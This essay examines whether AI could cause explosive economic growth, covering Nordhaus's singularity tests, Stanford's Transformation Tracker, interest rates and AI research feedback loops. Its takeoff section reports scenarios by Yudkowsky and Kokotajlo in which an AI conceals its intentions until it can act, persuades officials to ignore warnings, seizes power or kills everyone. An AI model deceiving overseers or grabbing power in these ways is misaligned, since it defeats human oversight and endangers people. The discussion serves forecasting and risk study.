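The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but overall economic growth did not speed up. Nordhaus argues that this is because people need things that aren't electronic, such as food, and because making most things still takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Rapid progress in computing therefore speeds up the whole economy only if information can easily replace those other inputs.

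In 1965, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon believed that computers would be able to do anything a person could, but he expected productivity to keep rising at about the usual pace, with almost all of the gains going to workers. He reached that conclusion by assuming that capital's share of income would stay nearly constant, and Nordhaus asked what would happen if it rose.

His model has two inputs, labour and capital, and the capital improves at a constant rate *h*. Output then grows at

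growth = α(*h* + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is the capital share. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, α shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly one, α stays constant and growth is steady. If it is above one, α rises towards 100%, labour stops mattering for output, and growth becomes

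growth = *h* − δ + *s* × (output / capital)

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Capital keeps improving, so each unit produces more every year and growth keeps rising. Suppose *h* is 10%, *s* is 20%, δ is 5%, and a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Growth is 15%. Ten years later, a unit of capital produces 1.36 units of output a year, and growth is 32%. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

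Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrank towards zero. A rough simulation with the same settings, a starting capital share of 30% and 5% depreciation gives a somewhat gentler path.

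| Year | Capital share | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4% |
| 20 | 44% | 7% |
| 40 | 61% | 12% |
| 50 | 71% | 17% |
| 60 | 81% | 26% |

The capital share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year at first. An observer several decades before explosive growth would see a slow rise that could have many causes.

### The seven tests of 2015

One of the seven tests is whether consumers spend a growing share of their budgets on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest. If they did, those goods would gain weight in total consumption and raise its growth rate. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending for up to 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share slightly, a pattern that makes goods count for less in real GDP growth as they become abundant. In a group of industries with reliable price data, this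 shift in spending slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol.

Even a positive result would not have meant a singularity. If spending shifted entirely to the fastest-improving sector, consumption would grow only as fast as that sector's productivity.

The other six tests concern production.

| What a singularity would do | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
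|---|---|---|
| Make productivity growth rise | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Push the capital share towards 100% | It rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Make capital goods cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | The price fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Make capital grow much faster than output | Capital fell relative to output, by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
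| Make information capital almost the whole capital stock | Software and research rose from 1.5% of private capital in 1960 to 5.2% in 2012 | Positive |
| Make wages grow ever faster | Real pay grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Information capital here means computers and other information equipment, software, and research and other intellectual property. Its individual parts grew very quickly. For example, the quantity of computers rose by 21% a year relative to output in the 1990s. But computers' share of the value of private capital was small, and fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, so their growth could not raise the total much.

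Nordhaus then estimated how long the two positive trends would take to reach a singularity, which he defined for this purpose as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passed that level when the capital share reached 80%. At its pace since 2000, the American capital share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take longer. By his figures, its total rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012, and at that rate of growth it would reach 80% after about 137 more years.

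He called this kind of extrapolation primitive. One weakness is that it assumes a steady pace, while in his model change speeds up as a singularity approaches. In the rough simulation above, extending the first few years in a straight line would put the capital share at 80% after about 80 years, but it gets there in about 60. That error is tolerable, but it would be much more serious if AI made capital a better substitute for labour than it had ever been, because trends from before 2013 would then be of little use for predicting the pace afterwards.

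### Could bad measurement hide a singularity?

The capital share and the share of information capital are useful tests because they compare sums of money and so don't depend on how statisticians turn spending into volumes. If official price indexes missed most of the improvement in software, measured real GDP growth would be too low, but the share of income going to capital would be almost unaffected. Someone who believes that chain-weighting or poor price data are hiding explosive growth still has to explain why these shares are moving so slowly.

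Nordhaus also tried to estimate the measurement errors directly. He argued that errors in the price of technology bought by businesses mostly don't affect the total. If free internet services helped an airline use its planes better, the airline would produce more with the same recorded inputs, and its measured productivity would rise. Businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, so most of the benefit should appear somewhere in the figures.

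Nordhaus made an arithmetic error when he estimated how much mismeasurement of information technology could affect measured growth. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. He wrote that if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10% a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure is ten times as large, 0.25 percentage points, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%.

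A second estimate has a similar problem. Nordhaus assumed that 245 million adults spend an hour and a half a day online, that a third of that time is personal, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than whatever it replaced. He put the total at $135 billion a year, but those assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 2% of GDP. Over twenty years, that would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth instead of the 0.04 he reported.

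Correcting both errors makes a difference of about a third of a percentage point a year, although he regarded 10% as an upper bound. That is enough to matter in an argument about whether productivity growth has slowed, but far too little to make a hidden singularity in 2015 plausible.

### From seven tests to six

Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version of the paper under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. In the introduction, he again tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near, and recommends the tests as early warning signs.

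People usually list six tests for this version. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* gives them as:

1. an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one
2. rising productivity growth
3. a rising capital share
4. a rising, and even accelerating, ratio of capital to output
5. a rising share of information capital
6. a rising amount of productivity growth that the standard accounts miss

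Four of these were already among the six production tests of 2015. The list leaves out the tests of wages, capital prices and consumer spending. The elasticity, which had been the model's central assumption, became a test. Nordhaus judged the evidence on it ambiguous, because estimates for the whole American economy are too close to one to be reliably distinguished from it. Measurement error also became a test. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, productivity should be rising rapidly in the industries that use them, but he found no broad rise of this kind.

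Some of Nordhaus's 2021 results describe an economy from long before ChatGPT because they use older data. His *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) includes a file of capital stocks last changed in June 2014 and productivity files from 2019.

### Which singularities would the tests miss?

All the production tests come from one model, in which capital easily replaces labour. In Jones and Tonetti's task models, the capital share can stay flat for decades and growth can still eventually explode. A flat capital share is therefore good evidence against Nordhaus's kind of singularity, but much weaker evidence that automation has stalled.

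*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another route. Nordhaus assumes that capital improves at a fixed rate from outside the model. In *Data-Driven Automation*, firms produce data as they operate, and the data make automation more productive. Data have diminishing returns, possibly steep ones, but they don't wear out. The model then links the productivity of capital, *A*, to output, *Y*:

*A* = *Y*^ω

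If ω is above zero, a larger economy has more productive capital and so grows faster, which is the feedback behind hyperbolic growth. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if capital and labour are not easy substitutes. Such an economy could therefore have a singularity despite failing Nordhaus's elasticity test.

So the tests are better at confirming one particular path to explosive growth than at ruling out every path. The exception is the test for rising productivity growth, which every path requires, but people could see that growth without any theory.

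### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched free dashboards on AI and the economy. One, the Transformation Tracker, follows twelve American indicators. Trammell is one of the researchers who work on the tracker, and Erik Brynjolfsson directs the lab. In 2015, Nordhaus had named Brynjolfsson as one of the few economists to argue for a mild form of the singularity.

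The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests (productivity growth, the capital share and information capital) and splits some of them into several series. It adds output, interest rates, energy and a measure of how much of a product's price goes to the owners of capital. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Rating | Lab's comment, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
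| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real interest rate, 10-year | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its old range |
| Capital share | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital share along the supply chain, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
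| Information equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research, share of business capital | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Primary energy use, growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation, growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

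The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation. Six ratings are neutral, four are mild and two are strong. None is in the fourth category, which is for evidence that contradicts a transformation.

The supply-chain measure adds the capital income earned by an industry's suppliers to the industry's own. Suppose an electronics maker pays 30 cents of each dollar of revenue to the owners of its capital, 30 cents to workers and 40 cents to suppliers. If half of what the suppliers receive eventually goes to capital, capital's share along the whole chain is 30 + 20, or 50%. At 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and the machines that make the parts, with no paid human work anywhere. That is the self-reproducing robot economy in which Trammell expects very high growth. The flat reading for electronics is therefore some of the clearest evidence in the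 tracker that such an economy has not begun, at least in the industry where one might expect it first.

The lab and Nordhaus disagree about energy. Nordhaus pointed out that the energy needed for a computation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, so computing could in theory expand enormously without using much more power. The lab expects rapid automation to need a lot of energy even if efficiency improves quickly. If Nordhaus is right, a neutral reading for energy is weak evidence either way.

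Nordhaus also wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, while the lab expects them to rise. The lab seems to be right even by Nordhaus's equations, in which each unit of capital produces more output every year and so earns a higher return.

### How the ratings work

The lab rates each indicator by comparing recent data with what its earlier behaviour would lead one to expect. The procedure has several steps.

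1. Fit a straight trend to the data from, typically, 1997 to 2019. Allow departures from the trend to persist, so that a high year tends to follow a high year.
2. Use the fitted trend to simulate many alternative histories, and fit the trend again to each, to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. From each new fit, simulate values for the years after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010.
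4. Compare the latest one-year average with the range of simulated one-year averages.

A reading at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence. One from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at the 95th or above as strong. Everything in between is neutral. (For shares, the lab first converts each share *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that the simulations can't produce a share above 100%.)

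The choice of 2010 matters because the simulations hold the old trend flat from that year instead of extending it to the present. The lab says it did this deliberately, so that a trend which merely continues would count as evidence.

Suppose a share rose by 0.3 percentage points a year from 1997 onward, with ordinary fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95th percentile is then about 2.5 points above the 2010 level, ignoring uncertainty about the trend. Without any effect from AI, the old trend would carry the share past that line in about eight years, by 2018 or 2019. By 2026 the share would be 4.8 points above the 2010 level, well within the "strong" category.

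This appears to be what happened with both of the strong ratings. The lab describes each as continuing a historical upward trend. Nordhaus's figures already showed software and research growing as a share of private capital between 1960 and 1990, and again by 2012. They also showed capital's share of income rising from about 2000. He cautioned that economists did not understand why that share had risen, and some analysts thought much of the increase came from housing or measurement problems. The standard figures also count depreciation as capital income, so a shift towards equipment that wears out quickly, such as computers, can raise the share without making anyone richer.

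One argument for the lab's choice is that a singularity could grow out of a trend that began decades ago. In Nordhaus's simulation, the capital share rises slowly for a long time before growth takes off. If each year's rise became part of the baseline, the test might never detect it. But with the lab's choice, a "strong" rating shows only how far a series has moved since 2010, not whether AI moved it.

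The same rule makes the test harder to pass when a series has a falling trend. Productivity growth was high in the computer boom and low in the 2010s, so its fitted trend probably slopes down, which would put the 2010 value above the trend's prediction for 2026. A modest recovery would then not count, because productivity growth would have to rise well above its 2010 level.

### How much do six out of twelve mean?

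If nothing had changed and the twelve series were independent, about 2.4 of them would be at or above the 80th percentile by chance, and the probability of six or more would be about 2%. But the series are far from independent, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence for a change. Output, TFP and labour productivity move together, as do the two energy series, and two of the measures of information capital include software.

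As a rough correction, suppose the twelve series formed four groups of three, and all the series in a group always got the same rating. Six high ratings would then mean that two of the four groups had passed the line, and the chance of at least two passing would be about 18%. Trends that continue from before 2010 raise that chance further. Excluding the two strong ratings for that reason leaves four mild ratings among ten series, compared with the two expected by chance.

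The neutral ratings need the same care. Suppose trend productivity growth was 2% in 2010 and yearly growth varies around it by 1.5 points, as in the calculations for the computer boom. If we ignore uncertainty about the trend, average growth over one year would have to reach about 3.3% to count as mild evidence and 4.5% as strong evidence.

| True growth after the change | Chance of at least "mild" in a given year | Chance of "strong" |
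|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 20% | 5% |
| 3% | 43% | 16% |
| 4% | 69% | 38% |
| 7% | 99% | 95% |

If underlying productivity growth rose by a full percentage point, a very large change by historical standards, the tracker would not detect it in more than half of all years. Its chance of detecting the change would not improve over time, because each rating uses only the latest year of data. A rise of five points would be hard to miss. The neutral ratings for output and productivity are therefore strong evidence against explosive growth in mid-2026, but very weak evidence against an acceleration on the scale of the 1990s.

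### Why the lab dropped the capital-to-output ratio

The lab left out three of Nordhaus's six tests. It considers the elasticity too hard to estimate promptly and consistently, and it plans to cover unmeasured productivity later with data from GDP-B. It omitted the ratio of capital to output because it has no agreed view on whether a singularity should raise or lower that ratio.

Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise faster and faster. The lab thinks it might rise at first, if firms build a lot of equipment before automation can raise output much, and then fall, because each unit of capital would produce more and more.

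Nordhaus's final equation supports the lab. Growth accelerates in that equation because output per unit of capital keeps rising, so capital per unit of output keeps falling. His prediction makes more sense if we count capital in what he calls efficiency units, so that a machine twice as productive counts as two machines. With this measure, the capital-output ratio rises during the transition and then levels off. Official figures adjust for quality in some kinds of capital, such as computers, but much less well in others, so they fall between the two definitions.

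Nordhaus's 2015 result, a ratio falling by 0.2% a year, counted as evidence against a singularity. Under the lab's reasoning, a falling ratio could equally be a late sign of one. Growth was too slow for anyone to read the result that way, but the example shows how easily a test can depend on details of the model behind it.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies can spend on data centres, chips and software, which counts as investment in the year they spend it, or people can use AI to produce more with the same hours and equipment. Both appear as growth in the accounts, but only the second would be a sign of the transformation that Nordhaus and the lab are looking for.

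Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. It also adds less than the headline spending suggests if firms import much of the equipment. GDP measures production inside the country, so statisticians add an imported server to investment and then subtract it as an import. For a single year,

contribution to growth ≈ (rise in AI investment − rise in imported AI equipment) / GDP

Here is a made-up example for an economy of $30 trillion in which imports account for 60% of AI spending.

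| Year | AI investment | Points added to growth, before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 billion | – | – |
| 1 | $600 billion | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2 | $700 billion | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 3 | $700 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $500 billion | −0.67 | −0.27 |

In year 3 companies spend more on AI than they did during the boom in year 1, but this spending adds nothing to growth. In year 4 they still spend more than at the start, but AI investment now lowers growth.

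Gains from using AI build up differently. Suppose AI lets 40% of workers do their jobs in about 5% less time, and they use the time saved to produce more. Output rises by roughly 2%. If that takes five years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period, and the economy keeps the extra output afterwards. The two effects in these examples are about the same size in a single year, so economists could not tell them apart from total GDP growth alone.

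Even the figure after imports doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without the boom, because most of the electricians and builders who work on data centres would have worked on something else. This matters more when the economy is already stretched. At the end of 2025, Dolan reported in the Reuters column carried by Zawya that American growth had been beating expectations since the tariff shock early that year, that the investment boom was accelerating, and that inflation was still well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. He thought shortages of workers, supplies and construction capacity would probably hold growth near its usual trend for the time being, and many forecasters he followed feared overheating in 2026. In those conditions, some data-centre spending would push up prices or displace other investment instead of adding to output.

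TFP is a better guide to the use of AI, because a building boom alone doesn't change it. Wider use of AI should raise TFP, including in industries that don't make technology. In July 2026 the tracker's readings looked more like a building boom than wider use of AI. Information equipment's share of business equipment had returned to its level of the early 2000s, electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual, and TFP growth had not changed. None of this is conclusive. The rise in information equipment counts only as mild evidence, and the share had been that high before, in the dot-com years.

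### What Brynjolfsson's own dashboards say about AI's effects

Surveys disagree about whether more Americans are using generative AI for work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that Gallup and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming find the share still climbing towards 50%, while a survey by Hartley and co-authors shows a fall. American firms use AI more than firms in Britain, Germany or Australia, but they expect their use to change little. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who has handed half their job to AI can both count as users, so even accurate figures would be weak evidence about output.

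The lab finds that since the release of ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen noticeably in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the less exposed ones. The difference fades among older workers. If AI caused the decline, it did so without visibly affecting national productivity, which is possible because this age group makes up only 7% of employment in the sample.

Brynjolfsson can explain the missing productivity with the J-curve, since firms may still be redesigning their work around AI. Acemoglu's much lower forecast also fits the readings, because an extra tenth of a point a year would be too small to see in the tracker. We therefore can't use the neutral productivity ratings to choose between them. We would need a credible estimate of how much uncounted work firms are putting into reorganising, or several more years to see whether it raises productivity.

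## Signs that could come before faster output growth

Growth of 10% a year would soon be obvious in the output figures, but anyone who wants time to prepare for it needs an earlier sign. People who study takeoff, the period in which AI's economic effects go from modest to overwhelming, disagree about whether output growth itself would provide that sign.

### What would come first?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. He also expects output to double over eight years (9% a year) before it doubles over two (41% a year).

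Most of what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be moderate under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definitions, which AI Impacts lists. Under those definitions, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years.

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a merely very powerful one. Companies try hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly continuously. The weaker system might bring growth of 50% a year, probably some years before the stronger one arrives. Everyone would then know from the growth figures that something extraordinary was happening before the stronger system existed.

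Smooth acceleration passes his test easily. On a hyperbola with Roodman's *B* of 0.55, the four-year doubling ends about five and a half years before the one-year doubling begins, and only a *B* above 2 would fail. But a takeoff can pass the test and still give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace people perfectly and that AI output triples every year. If we hold the output of people constant, growth looks like this:

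| Year | AI output, compared with people's | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | – |
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

With a little ordinary growth added, output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth. This takeoff counts as slow, yet annual growth rises from 7% to 100% in only three years. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the takeoff would count as fast. The first year in which total output doubled would begin with AI producing an eighth as much as people, and AI would have added only about 12% to output over the previous four years.

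Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects no such run-up. In his main scenario, annual growth stays at perhaps 5% until an AI kills everyone, without ever reaching 3,000%. He thinks Christiano is wrong to assume that a system with 95% of the technology would have a good part of the impact. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy. For example, if approval takes most of the time needed to bring a vaccine to market, designing one in an hour instead of a day makes very little difference. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would also have reason to wait until it could hide all of them.

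Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to run an economy, whereas companies do select AI systems for usefulness. He also finds it hard to believe that a company would spend $1 billion on a system and suddenly earn $100 billion a year from it, because investors would have noticed the opportunity earlier. His argument is good for products that companies want to sell, but weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the decisive system never reaches the market.

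Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 below 4%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, although the strictest version of the challenge also required formal proofs and an open-source system. The result supports Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly a skill can appear. It provides little evidence about output, because Christiano had already said that a gold medal could come well before any large economic effect.

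Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is certain how fast AI takeoff will be. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The point of no return

In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a different case against relying on output. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, says that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues as follows:

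1. Faster growth of world output would be an effect of new AI capabilities.
2. A point of no return would also be an effect of new AI capabilities.
3. The two may need different capabilities, and each follows its capabilities after a different delay.
4. So either could come first, possibly by years, and anyone who expects them together has to explain why.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system could be worth $1 million a day to a political faction. New products need factories, testing and distribution, which take time, but power can be seized quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves. An AI might also only have to persuade officials to ignore the people warning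 about it, which is surely easier than speeding up the world economy.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. By his account, world output was still on its old path then, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, readers debate whether growth was already high by historical standards around 1700. Even if it was, nobody had the data to notice at the time, so the precedent still shows that power can shift before people see growth accelerate. But much of the conquest of the Americas was due to epidemics, so the precedent is a poor guide to how fast a technological lead turns into power, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on it.

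The best objection he considers is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than ways to take over, so growth should speed up somewhat first. He replies that growth would speed up only after AI had automated an unusually large share of tasks, say 30%, and that by then it could probably also do something dangerous. The task models partly support this. With an elasticity of 0.3, making 30% of the economy's work free raises output by about 17% if the displaced workers and capital sit idle, or 1.5% a year over a decade. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, output rises by about 66%, or 5% a year, which would be visible.

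He concludes only that the order is uncertain. He later put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70%, or closer to 85% if it is defined by output doublings. Christiano put it at 30%. A more recent argument for the same view is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave weaker systems too little time to double the economy first.

Output growth can therefore mislead even someone who reads it correctly. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests asking which measures would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. The number of typists and their pay would have shown it. A useful early sign is similarly close to the cause, so it changes before the effect has spread through the economy.

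### Long-term interest rates

Interest rates might move first of all, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more. Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

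Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring either abundance or extinction soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon. Rates were low when the paper was written, so the three concluded that markets expected neither outcome within the next few decades.

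A small chance of explosive growth would be much harder to see in interest rates than the simple rule suggests. A bond is worth most to its owner in the futures where they are poorest, so the ordinary future dominates its price. Suppose investors think there is a probability *p* that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time and stay there. With θ at 1, the yield on a bond that matures in *T* years rises by

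−ln(1 − *p* + *p* × e^(−0.28 × (*T* − 5))) / *T*

| Probability of explosive growth in five years | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 14 | 23 |

If investors were convinced that explosive growth was coming, the rise in real interest rates would be obvious. If they thought the chance was 5% or 10%, the rise would be no bigger than one caused by an ordinary change in monetary policy. Between late 2021 and late 2023, the 10-year real yield on American government bonds rose by more than three percentage points, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Someone using this table alone would have inferred roughly a one in three chance of explosive growth. Larger government deficits and borrowing for data centres can also raise rates. Borrowing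 for data centres shows confidence in AI as a business, but not necessarily in explosive growth.

Interest rates can also fail to rise before a transformation. The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one saver who will share in the gains, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which lowers rates. Bond investors may also be wrong. They have money at stake, but they have never experienced explosive growth, and few could profit from correctly predicting an event thirty years away.

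In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly by looking at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, that means investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. This counts against the idea that each impressive model convinced investors a growth explosion was coming. It is weaker evidence about how much investors already expected from AI, because yields react only to surprises. Yields could fall after the release of a very good model if investors had expected a better one.

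The Stanford tracker's "mild" rating for the 10-year real rate is weak evidence that transformative AI is starting, because many other things move interest rates. A rise of a few percentage points in several countries at once, with inflation steady and no jump in government borrowing, would be much stronger evidence.

### Share prices and investment

Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, so it can rise years before the company earns them.

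The stock market as a whole is a worse sign. Faster growth raises future profits, but by the Ramsey rule it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If profits grow as fast as consumption forever and investors receive all of them as dividends, the ratio of share prices to dividends is

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1)*g*)

When θ is 1, expected growth doesn't affect the ratio. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1%, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% lowers the ratio from 33 to 9. Share prices in general could therefore fall because investors expected explosive growth. AI companies' share prices could still rise if investors expected these companies to take a larger portion of all profits, but that rise would reflect an expected transfer of profits as much as expected growth.

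Investment is a more reliable sign than a share price, because companies have to spend money on it. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each $100 billion of equipment has to earn about $26 billion a year after running costs. A group of companies that invests $400 billion every year would eventually need about $530 billion a year from the equipment in use, or 1.8% of GDP in a $30 trillion economy. Investment on this scale implies that someone expects a very large industry, though not necessarily explosive growth. Some of the industry's income could be money that customers now spend at older businesses.

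Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that computing power, measured by the total stock of AI chips, grows about 3.3-fold a year. They put the growth of AI companies' revenue at around threefold a year, with some outliers, but note that investors still finance much of what the companies spend. Revenue is therefore a better test of whether AI is useful now than spending, which better reflects what investors hope for. A boom like the dot-com one could raise spending even if the use of AI never justified it.

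Most companies that use AI have not yet seen much effect from it. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2026 survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is far below anything Christiano would call a takeoff.

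### AI research inside the laboratories

Automation of AI research could be the earliest sign that reflects more than expectations. If AI systems help build better ones, which then help more, AI progress could speed up greatly inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changes.

National accounts are badly suited to showing gains in research productivity, because statisticians generally value a company's own research at what it costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 billion a year on research, which is 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy. If AI makes that research ten times as productive and the budget stays the same, measured investment doesn't change, and neither does the rest of GDP until the laboratory sells something new.

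Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving software alone. It finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, systems that fully automated AI development could produce dramatically better systems within months, using a fixed stock of chips. This could happen without a rise in the usual signs of a boom, such as orders for chips and electricity.

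In Tom Davidson's earlier work, too, AI contributes to AI research somewhat before it contributes as much elsewhere. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises his forecast that AI would take a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Output would have time to respond during a 12.5-year transition, but it might not if the transition took only 0.8 years.

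### How strong is the loop?

Automating some research, or even all of it, doesn't guarantee an acceleration. Further improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of research on AI > 1

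The first factor is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches a given level of capability with less computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1. The estimate of the last factor uses Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points.

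So the loop can sustain itself only if seven extra points triple research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, seven points less than double research productivity, and the loop fades unless outside inputs keep growing.

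On their figures, the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so its effects fade but still add up. An improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AI may therefore already multiply the effect of human research without being able to accelerate on its own.

The estimate depends heavily on numbers that outsiders know poorly. We can recalculate the 15% threshold using other growth rates.

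| Yearly growth in efficiency of algorithms | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that were right and everything else stayed the same, a 9% gain would already be above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort now grows much faster than threefold, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

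Their paper also describes a second way to estimate the gain per point, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of research spending that goes to inference, which here means running finished models to do research. The second, γ, measures how much a smarter AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on inference to reach a gain of 15%. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget would be slightly too little. A gain of 9% would require a share of 30% to 60%. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments. So either engineers exaggerate how much AI helps them, or the estimates of γ, which are several years old, are too low for current models.

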